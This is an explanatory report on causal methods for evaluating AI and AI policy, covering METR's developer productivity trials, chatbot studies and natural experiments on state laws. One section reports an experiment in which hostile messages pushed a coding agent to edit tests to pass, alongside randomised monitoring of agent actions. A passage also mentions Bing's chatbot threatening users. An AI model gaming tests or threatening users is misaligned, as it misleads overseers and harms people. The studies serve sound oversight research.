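Tests of newer models have also been mostly written. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 biologists with PhDs, plans written with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for plans written with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model gave novices more help with planning than a rival model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the sample was small and one result was a marked outlier, Reflection writes that it can conclude only that neither model offers material help to novices. That conclusion is too strong for such data. A small, noisy trial cannot reliably rule out an effect, and comparing two models shows which helps more, not how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection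 has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Programmers who felt faster

Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research depend partly on how much it speeds up programming, and much of the evidence comes from asking programmers how much faster it makes them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such beliefs with measured times. The study comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

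In one experiment, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use. Each developer worked under both conditions, which removes stable differences in skill from the comparison. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers could not appear more productive by splitting one job into several.

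Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI, but afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect on their time.

The trial also shows how chance can skew a small experiment. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks were, by chance, slightly harder. The developers had estimated each task's length before random assignment, and adjusting for those estimates reduced the figure to 19%. The treatment could not have affected estimates made beforehand, so this avoids the problem of adjusting for a mediator.

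In the trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though they took longer, so counting lines would have suggested that AI sped them up. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate may well be right, because tools had improved greatly by 2026, but it rests on an assumption that failed in the only trial that could test it.

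### When people refuse the control group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
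| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By a rough calculation, the change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce. But the ten participants who returned chose to do so, and METR calls the new data an unreliable signal.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

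A trial underestimates the average time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16%. That figure is correct for the tasks in the trial, because the coin toss still works, but it is too low for the developer's work as a whole. Developers who stay out of the trial because AI helps them a great deal lower the estimate in the same way.

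After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This weakens the comparison even for the tasks in the trial. If developers abandon the slowest tasks when working without AI, the ones they finish make that way of working look faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because developers using several AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

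METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits that view. It estimates a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers had most reason to withhold those tasks, and leaving them out would lower the average saving.

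METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

### Which chatbot findings are causal?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). But people chose for themselves how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28.

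The study's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but does not account for later events. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The researchers correctly write in the abstract that usage "correlated" with these outcomes, but in one heading they write that it "impacts" them.

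| Finding | What the researchers compared | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| People talked longer to voice chatbots | Randomised groups | Yes |
| Voice users were less lonely and less dependent for a given amount of use | Randomised groups, adjusted for time spent | Only under further assumptions |
| Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent | People who chose different amounts of use | No |
| Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks | The same people before and after | No |

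The first row shows the clearest result. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. They were randomly assigned to these versions, so the chatbot's design caused the difference in time spent.

The second row is less secure because of that same difference. Time spent is a mediator, so adjusting for it removes part of the design's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voice lowers loneliness by 0.04 points for any given amount of use but also makes people talk for a minute longer, which adds 0.03 points. Offering the voice then lowers loneliness by only 0.01 points in total. A company deciding whether to offer it needs this total effect, which it could estimate by comparing the randomised groups without adjusting for time.

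Adjusting for time spent also compares people who are no longer alike. Someone who spends 15 minutes a day with a plain text chatbot may be more in need of company than someone who spends 15 minutes a day with one that has a charming voice. Time spent is a collider, since both the chatbot's design and the person's loneliness affect it.

The last row doesn't show that chatbots reduced loneliness, because the study had no group without a chatbot. As Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could explain the fall. A regulator considering a daily limit would learn more from a trial that randomly assigned some users a limit and others none.

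### Proposed rules for such trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), presented at a workshop that summer, is meant to prevent errors like these. Its 33 guidelines are based on five questions: whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the treatment caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics are adequate, and whether others can check the work. The recommendations include recording the exact model version and watching for secret AI use in the control group.

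The guidelines also include a template for stating results. In that form, METR's first finding is that between February and June 2025, allowing 16 experienced developers to use early-2025 AI tools on projects they knew well raised their task times by an estimated 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with banning generative AI. The summary "AI slows programmers down" omits nearly all of these details.

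Another guideline is to make strong claims about new effects only when the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown METR found would count only as suggestive. The stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. That is a serious drawback when testing for dangerous capabilities, where missing an effect could be worse than a false alarm. Nobody has yet shown that following these guidelines makes studies better.

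### Randomising checks on AI agents

Trials can also test safeguards directly. A company that has people or stronger models review some of an agent's actions will usually pick the riskiest ones, which can make reviews look harmful, as with workplace inspections. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by randomising reviews at each decision within an agent's run. In one experiment, an agent handled requests from simulated shop customers. Each time it proposed using a tool, for example to cancel an order, the proposal was randomly assigned either to be reviewed by a stronger model or to go ahead without review.

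One run contains many decisions, so a few thousand runs can show which kinds of action are worth reviewing. The researchers distinguish the effect of one review from the effect of a rule that reviews every action of a certain kind. The two can differ because a review changes what the agent does next. If either of two reviews would catch the same mistake, each is valuable alone, but adding the second to the first helps little.

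To test their method, they used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the gain from nine such rules, then tried each rule in 456 new runs. All nine rules helped, and for eight the measured gain fell within the predicted interval.

Reviews may have been more useful for some actions than the average suggests. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing actions that involved times and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers looked at 49 groups of actions, and if reviews did nothing, two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. They recommend separate trials to confirm such results.

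They also randomly sent an agent either a neutral note or a hostile message after failed attempts at a coding problem. The hostile message encouraged the agent to break the rules by editing the tests. It raised violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2) when the agent had passed at least 80% of the tests, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when it had passed fewer than half. A developer could use such results to focus its monitoring where agents are most vulnerable.

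These experiments used small models on existing benchmarks, so their results, like other benchmark scores, are a limited guide to harm. But the experiments avoid METR's recruitment problem, and researchers can repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

### How long does a result last, and for whom?

Trials with people take much longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later. In an account of the trial's lessons, one of the researchers reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Because most of the costs are fixed, adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

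The account proposes a large trial about every six months, to check whether the quick tests that developers run on each new model still predict what people can do with it. Some risky models would stay in use for months before a trial revealed the problem. That may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards later, but not if it has released the model's weights for anyone to download.

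A trial measures the model and its users together, so its results can go out of date as people learn to use the model better, even if the model never changes. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, though this might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report a trial with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024, before METR's trial. They found that AI made the engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. This was a better result than METR's despite the older tools, so the difference probably comes from the work or the people rather than the age of the tools. Google's engineers all did the same assigned task, while METR's developers worked on large projects they knew very well.

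If a trial shows how the effect varies, researchers can recalculate it for another group, much as they adjust for a confounder:

effect in the new group = sum over z of (effect for type z) × (share of type z in the new group)

Suppose AI makes work on familiar code take 10% longer and work on unfamiliar code take 30% less time. It would then add 6% to the total time in a trial where 90% of the work is on familiar code, but save 10% in a company where half of it is. Both figures are correct, and quoting either as "the effect of AI" would be misleading. The calculation assumes that the trial and the company don't differ in any other way that matters, such as the version of the model they use.

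Reweighting also needs some people of every type in the trial. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so reweighting their data cannot show what AI would do for a trained virologist, who may be closer to being able to cause harm and better at spotting a model's mistakes. METR calls for trials with experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define.

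Other dangers need their own trials. The gap between computer-based tests and physical work that appeared in biology may be much smaller in cybersecurity, because an attacker can carry out much of a cyberattack at a keyboard. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, reports a randomised trial in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity tasks between September 2025 and January 2026.

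## What can be learned when a policy cannot be randomised?

A law usually applies to everyone in its territory from the same day, so researchers cannot randomly assign which companies must obey it. To estimate the law's effect, they need a comparison that shows what would have happened without it. This can be another place that had no such law, a weighted average of several such places, or organisations that narrowly fell outside the law.

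### Comparing changes instead of levels

The American study of workplace safety certificates used difference-in-differences, which has a simple formula:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, a state starts requiring doctors to check every hospital discharge note that an AI model writes. Harmful errors fall from 40 to 24 per 10,000 notes. In a neighbouring state without the rule, they fall from 20 to 16 because the software improved. The rule's estimated effect is (24 − 40) − (16 − 20), or 12 fewer errors per 10,000 notes.

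The subtraction removes lasting differences between the states, such as older patients in one of them, and any change that affects both equally. The result is the effect of the rule only if the two states would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the states moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because something else may have happened in one state in the year the rule began.

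The assumption also depends on whether researchers measure change as a number or a percentage. Errors in the neighbouring state fell by 4, or 20%. If better software removes a fifth of errors everywhere, the first state's errors would have fallen from 40 to 32 without the rule, so the rule prevented 8 errors rather than 12. The choice matters less when the two places start from similar levels.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

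At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to estimate how losing the chatbot affected programmers. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users for four working days before the ban and four after it, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. In simplified form, their equation is

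output of user i on day t = β × D + user effect + day effect + trend + error

D is 1 for Italian users once the ban has started and 0 otherwise. The user effect absorbs lasting differences between people, such as skill, and the day effect absorbs whatever affects every country on a given day. β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

Across all users, the ban had no clear effect on the chance that someone produced any work on a given day. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, that chance rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.0 points, though a slightly different measure of output gave a clearer increase. Project owners also accepted more of these users' suggested edits. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and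 Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT errors they could not easily spot, though ChatGPT may instead have distracted them.

The researchers repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter 2022. Neither test produced a similar pattern, so ordinary differences between Italian and other programmers are an unlikely explanation. But they calculated their margins of error as if each user were a separate piece of evidence, while the ban affected only one country. If something else disrupted work in Italy that week, it would have affected thousands of users at once, and the margins of error would not reflect it.

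The estimate also measures the effect of the ban, not of losing AI completely. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, and GitHub's AI coding tool remained available.

A study's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian users became less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. That result suggests that the ban hurt programmers, while the later version suggests that it helped novices. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal instead, and also looks at what happened when the ban ended. If the ban changed programmers' work, lifting it should tend to reverse the change, and a coincidence is less likely to produce both the change and its reversal than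 the change alone.

These studies all measure how access to ChatGPT affected programmers' work, but none measures safety or whether the ban achieved its purpose of protecting people's personal data.

### Organisations on either side of a threshold

Many laws apply only above a certain size. Regression discontinuity is a design that compares organisations just above such a threshold with those just below it:

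effect at the threshold = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

Education researchers invented regression discontinuity in 1960, and Cinelli and colleagues note that few others used it for decades. It could be used to study a law that requires an outside test of hiring software at companies that screen at least 10,000 applicants a year. A company with 10,100 applicants is probably much like one with 9,900. If complaints of discrimination are sharply lower just above the threshold than just below it, the test is the likely reason, provided that everything else that affects complaints changes smoothly with size. The result applies only to companies near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about one that screens a million people.

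The comparison is misleading if companies choose which side of the threshold to be on. Suppose the test has no effect, careful companies get 2 complaints a year, and careless ones get 12. There are 100 companies just below the threshold and 100 just above it, and 30 in each group are careless. The 30 careless companies above the threshold then turn away a few applicants to drop below it and avoid the test.

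| | Companies just below | Average complaints | Companies just above | Average complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they move | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| After they move | 130 | 6.6 | 70 | 2.0 |

The test now seems to cut complaints by 70%, although no company has changed how it treats applicants. The uneven numbers of companies, 130 and 70, are a warning sign. A legislature could prevent the problem by basing the duty on the number of applicants in a year before anyone had proposed the law.

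The design would be of little use for studying frontier developers even if none of them tried to avoid the thresholds, because so few are near one. California and New York also use the same revenue threshold, so a jump at that point would combine the effects of both laws.

### Building a comparison from several places

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison, but a mixture does. In the synthetic control method, researchers choose weights for several untreated places so that their weighted average closely follows the treated place in the years before the policy. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimate for each later year t is

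effect in year t = treated place's outcome − sum over j of (weight of place j) × (outcome in place j)

Suppose that state A passes a law that makes banks delay payments they suspect are due to deepfake scams. These are invented losses from such scams, in dollars per resident:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| State B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
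| State C | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Half B, half C | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

An equal mixture of B and C matches state A exactly for three years, though neither resembles A on its own. In year 4 the mixture has losses of $22 per resident and A has $19, so the law seems to have saved $3 per resident.

That conclusion assumes the mixture would have kept matching state A without the law, which is easier to believe after ten years of close agreement than after three. It also assumes the law did not affect the other states. If scammers responded by targeting people in B and C instead, losses there would rise and the law would look better than it was. If state A had higher losses than every other state, no weighted average of those states could match it.

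To judge whether chance could explain the gap, researchers repeat the calculation for each untreated state as if it had passed the law. If state A has the largest gap out of 20 states, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 20. With only B and C for comparison, it would be one in three.

Companies can make these methods easier to use by introducing changes in some places before others. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison in a difference-in-differences analysis, then checks the result with synthetic control. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable outcome later. An AI developer could introduce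 a safeguard country by country in the same way, and would learn more by choosing the order at random.

### What happened under state election laws?

Few researchers have estimated the effect of an AI law. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked at US state laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it. Twenty-six states passed such laws between 2019 and 2025. The researchers gathered data on 12,977 candidates and ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and X posts they could find.

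One of their regressions suggests that disclosure requirements were associated with about 6% more AI content, and bans with 15% more. It adjusts for party, funding and other features of the campaign, but only partly for lasting differences between states. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to pass a law.

The researchers then used a form of difference-in-differences. It compares candidates under a law with candidates in the same state before the law and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. The increase disappeared:

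| Candidates for | Change in AI content under a law (transformed units) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal office | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State office | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal office | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that only federal candidates used less AI content under the laws, but caution that even this is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The contrast between federal and state candidates is also weak, because the two estimates are close and the one for state candidates differs mainly in being less precise.

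The outcome is a poor match for what the laws regulate. Most of them cover only deceptive content, and only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, whereas the study counts all the AI content its detectors could find. A law could eliminate deceptive deepfakes and barely change that total. It could also lead campaigns to disguise their use of AI, which would lower the total even if they used as much AI as before.

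Another problem arises when states adopt a law at different times. Suppose that a law lowers some harm by 2 points in its first year and by 4 points from its second. State A passes it in 2024 and state B in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the law's effect grows by 2 points in both states, so comparing their changes makes B's law appear to have no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing B only with states that have not yet passed the law. The standard method that Gueorguieva and colleagues used can include comparisons with states that already have the law.

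It also matters whether a study estimates the effect of a rule or of the behaviour the rule demands. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses staggered difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of AI adoption on each developer's monthly output at a company where a "2x mandate" prompted developers to adopt AI. It does not separately estimate the effect of the mandate, which could be smaller.

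### Can state laws reveal anything about frontier developers?

Illinois's law on frontier developers takes effect at the same time as New York's, a year after California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

A natural experiment that compares states with and without an AI law can miss the law's effect, because the same few developers operate in every state. Suppose that California's law leads a developer to fix a fault in its model, and harm in California falls from 10 to 8 cases per million users. If people in other states use the same model, harm there will fall by the same amount. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect would then be zero, although the law prevented a fifth of the harm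 everywhere.

Cinelli and colleagues use the term interference for this problem, in which one unit's treatment affects the outcomes of others. The usual methods assume there is no interference. Comparing developers instead of states does not solve the problem, because the exempt developers are smaller, build different models, and may copy the safety practices of the covered ones.

Because the New York and Illinois laws start at the same time, researchers will not be able to tell which one caused a change in 2027. The effect of the Illinois audits should be easier to measure because the audits start a year after the rest of that law. If researchers record each developer's practices during 2027, they can see what changes in 2028. But some developers will probably improve their practices in 2027 to prepare for the audits, and a comparison between the two years would miss that benefit.

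Every large developer will also face its first audit at about the same time, so there will be no unaudited group for comparison. If the law allows it, Illinois could instead make a comparison within each developer by having auditors examine a random half of the developer's safety controls in depth in the first year and the other half in the second. After the first year, a separate team could test both halves and count the faults remaining in each.

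State laws on hospitals, employers and other users of AI are easier to study, because many of these organisations operate in only one state.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An unmeasured confounder can mislead researchers even when they choose a sensible comparison. They can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to explain away a result.

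The classic case is smoking. By the 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Sceptics suggested that a hidden trait, perhaps a gene, made people both smoke and get cancer. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that if smoking were harmless and the trait caused the cancer, each group's cancer rate would depend only on the share of its members with the trait. To produce a ninefold difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it, and if 12% of non-smokers had it, a ninefold difference would be impossible. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the 1959 conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

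*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how they also answered the selection argument that the non-smokers who joined the studies were unusually healthy. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed as the studies went on, but it widened.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended Cornfield's argument to any kind of confounder. Let a be how many times more common the confounder is in one group than in the other, and b how many times it multiplies the risk. The largest relative risk that it could produce by itself is

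a × b / (a + b − 1)

In the first invented example about safety teams, wide deployment was four times as common among labs without a team, and it quadrupled the risk of an incident. The formula gives 16/7, or about 2.3, enough to explain the false relative risk of 34/16, or about 2.1.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced this to a single number, the E-value. It is the answer when a and b are equal and just large enough to explain the observed relative risk, RR:

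E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for smoking and lung cancer deaths in one large study is 20.9. For a relative risk below 1, the E-value is calculated from its inverse. A claim of 30% fewer incidents, like those from the surveys of executives, is a relative risk of 0.7. Its inverse is about 1.43, so the E-value is 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43), or about 2.2.

Careless management could explain the whole difference if it were 2.2 times as common among companies without a safety programme and made incidents 2.2 times as likely. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. Even 2.2 for both may not be enough. If 44% of companies without a programme and 20% of those with one were careless, and carelessness made incidents 2.2 times as likely, the resulting difference would be only 19%. To produce a 30% difference, carelessness would have to make incidents nearly four times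 as likely.

VanderWeele and Ding write that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science. But companies can easily differ that much in how much AI they use, and the surveys did not adjust for it. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely confounders, comparing the E-value with the strength of measured ones, and calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If the interval around 0.7 ran from 0.5 to 0.95, the second E-value would be only 1.3.

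The E-value formula covers only confounding, not selection or measurement error. The rough relative risk of 7.7 from IBM's figures on AI access controls has an E-value of about 15, which looks almost as strong as the one for smoking. But the study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, and a small change in what counts as a "proper" control could cut the relative risk to 1.3, with an E-value of 1.9. Mathur's *Sensitivity Analyses for Unmeasured Confounding and Other Biases in Observational Studies* describes software for later methods that can also allow for selection bias and measurement error.

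### Outcomes that the policy should not change

A negative control is a comparison in which the policy should have no effect. If an effect appears anyway, something else is probably producing it. Kreitmeir and Raschky's imaginary ban, set a week before the real one, is an example.

Researchers can also check an outcome that the policy cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. An AI safety programme should not reduce back injuries among warehouse workers, but good management might. Suppose that companies with a programme have 30% fewer AI incidents and 25% fewer back injuries than companies without one. If management affects both outcomes equally, the programme itself reduces AI incidents by 1 − 0.70/0.75, or about 7%. That assumption is strong, so the 7% is rough, but the result would make it hard to credit the programme with the full 30%. If back injuries were equally common in both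 groups, good management would be a less likely explanation for the difference in AI incidents, though the amount of AI each company uses could still explain it.

Evidence about how a policy works can help too. If audits prevent incidents by finding faults, there should be records of faults that auditors found and developers then fixed. Incidents caused by the kinds of faults auditors look for should also fall more than others. A fall in incidents without such records would suggest another cause, unless developers had fixed the faults before the auditors arrived.

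In the election study, Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 posts on X with images that their detector had classed as AI-made. None had a disclosure. Many of the images were probably not deceptive enough for the laws to apply, but there is no sign in these posts that the laws made labelling common.

### What to measure before a law starts

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both need data from before the law. A new duty to report incidents cannot provide them, because the count begins with the law. A government that wants to know later whether its law worked would need to collect, for at least a few years beforehand:

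- harms recorded by a source that the law does not affect, such as insurance claims or hospital records
- exposure, by month and by state
- which organisations already do what the law will require, and when they started
- the size of each organisation before the bill became public, so that later moves across the threshold are visible
- the same information for organisations that the law will exempt.

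Monthly figures are much more useful than annual ones, because two annual figures cannot show whether the groups were already diverging before the law started. The definitions also have to stay the same after the law starts, even if the law introduces its own.

New York and Illinois have less than a month before their laws take effect. They can still recover some earlier data, since insurers and hospitals keep old records, and the states could ask developers to preserve their usage logs from 2026. Illinois has all of 2027 to collect a baseline for the audits.

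## How much causal evidence should a government wait for?

Collecting several years of data before a law starts delays the law by several years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does nothing or does harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

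The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media, but the evidence on dangers that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also find little evidence on how well developers' risk management works in practice. A government may therefore be unsure both how much harm AI will do and whether a proposed rule would reduce it.

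### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harms from advanced AI. He said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that year that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect real risks.

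Their main reason is that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

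The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. It recommends disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, partly because these would supply evidence that is now missing. Casper and colleagues want much the same measures, which they call "process" regulation because they govern how developers work. They contrast these with "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. The remaining dispute is mostly about how sure a government should be before it imposes such rules.

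Others doubt that even the process rules are worthwhile. The policy analyst Adam Thierer warns in the R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that a broad duty to report incidents would be cumbersome and might "not produce information that's all that useful". He prefers a narrower system for critical incidents.

### A decision example

Suppose that a rule would cost $3 million a year, and that the harm it addresses has an expected cost of $50 million a year. Companies that already do what the rule requires cause 30% less of this harm. If the whole difference is causal, the rule will save $15 million a year. If it is a selection effect, the rule will save nothing. Writing p for the probability that it is causal, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

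15p − 3

The rule's expected net benefit is positive when p, the probability that the association is causal, is above 0.2, so the rule can be worth adopting even if the association is probably not causal. A government that insisted on being 95% sure would be treating the rule as though it cost $14.25 million.

Part of an association may be causal. The rule pays for itself if its expected reduction is more than 6%, since 6% of $50 million is $3 million. A government might think its rule equally likely to achieve the 20% reduction in the American study of workplace safety certificates or no reduction. The expected reduction would then be 10%, which is enough.

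The rule could also increase harm, perhaps because paperwork takes engineers away from testing. If there is a 20% chance that it increases harm by 10%, the expected gain falls by $1 million and p has to exceed 0.27.

The stakes affect how large p must be before a government acts, but they should not affect anyone's estimate of p. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts of endocrine disrupting chemicals* quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who thought that a scientific judgement about causation should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it", but that a practical decision has to take the consequences into account. Regulators sometimes act on weak evidence of harm. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives the example of a food additive that a government may ban on such evidence because hardly anyone would miss it.

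### What is it worth to find out first?

If p is 0.15, the rule loses an average of $0.75 million a year, so the government should not adopt it on the present evidence. If a study could first settle whether the rule works, there is a 15% chance that the government would find that it does and adopt it, for a net gain of $12 million. Otherwise, the government would not adopt the rule and would lose nothing. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.15 × $12 million, or $1.8 million, for the study.

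| p | Best choice without a study | Expected gain without a study | Expected gain knowing the truth | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | Do nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | Either | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | Adopt the rule | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | Adopt the rule | 10.5 | 10.8 | 0.3 |

Research is most valuable when p is close to the threshold, because it is then most likely to prevent an expensive mistake. At p = 0.9, a $1 million study would be a waste of money.

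Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study detects an effect 80% of the time if there is one, and reports one 5% of the time if there is none. At p = 0.15, this study is worth 0.15 × 0.8 × 12 − 0.85 × 0.05 × 3, or about $1.3 million, compared with $1.8 million for a study that is never wrong.

### Severity, delay and reversibility

If the expected loss were $500 million instead of $50 million, the rule would be worth adopting at any p above 0.02. But people disagree about the expected loss from rare catastrophes. An expected loss of $50 million a year could come from a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. A critic who thinks the chance is ten times lower would put the expected loss at $5 million, which is too low to justify spending $3 million on the rule even if it certainly works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, go further and call estimates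 of the risk from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

A government that distrusts such estimates can instead calculate how large the risk must be to justify the rule. At p = 0.5, the rule pays for itself if the expected loss is above $20 million a year. A $50 billion disaster reaches that threshold if its yearly chance is one in 2,500. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above or below that level than to estimate it exactly.

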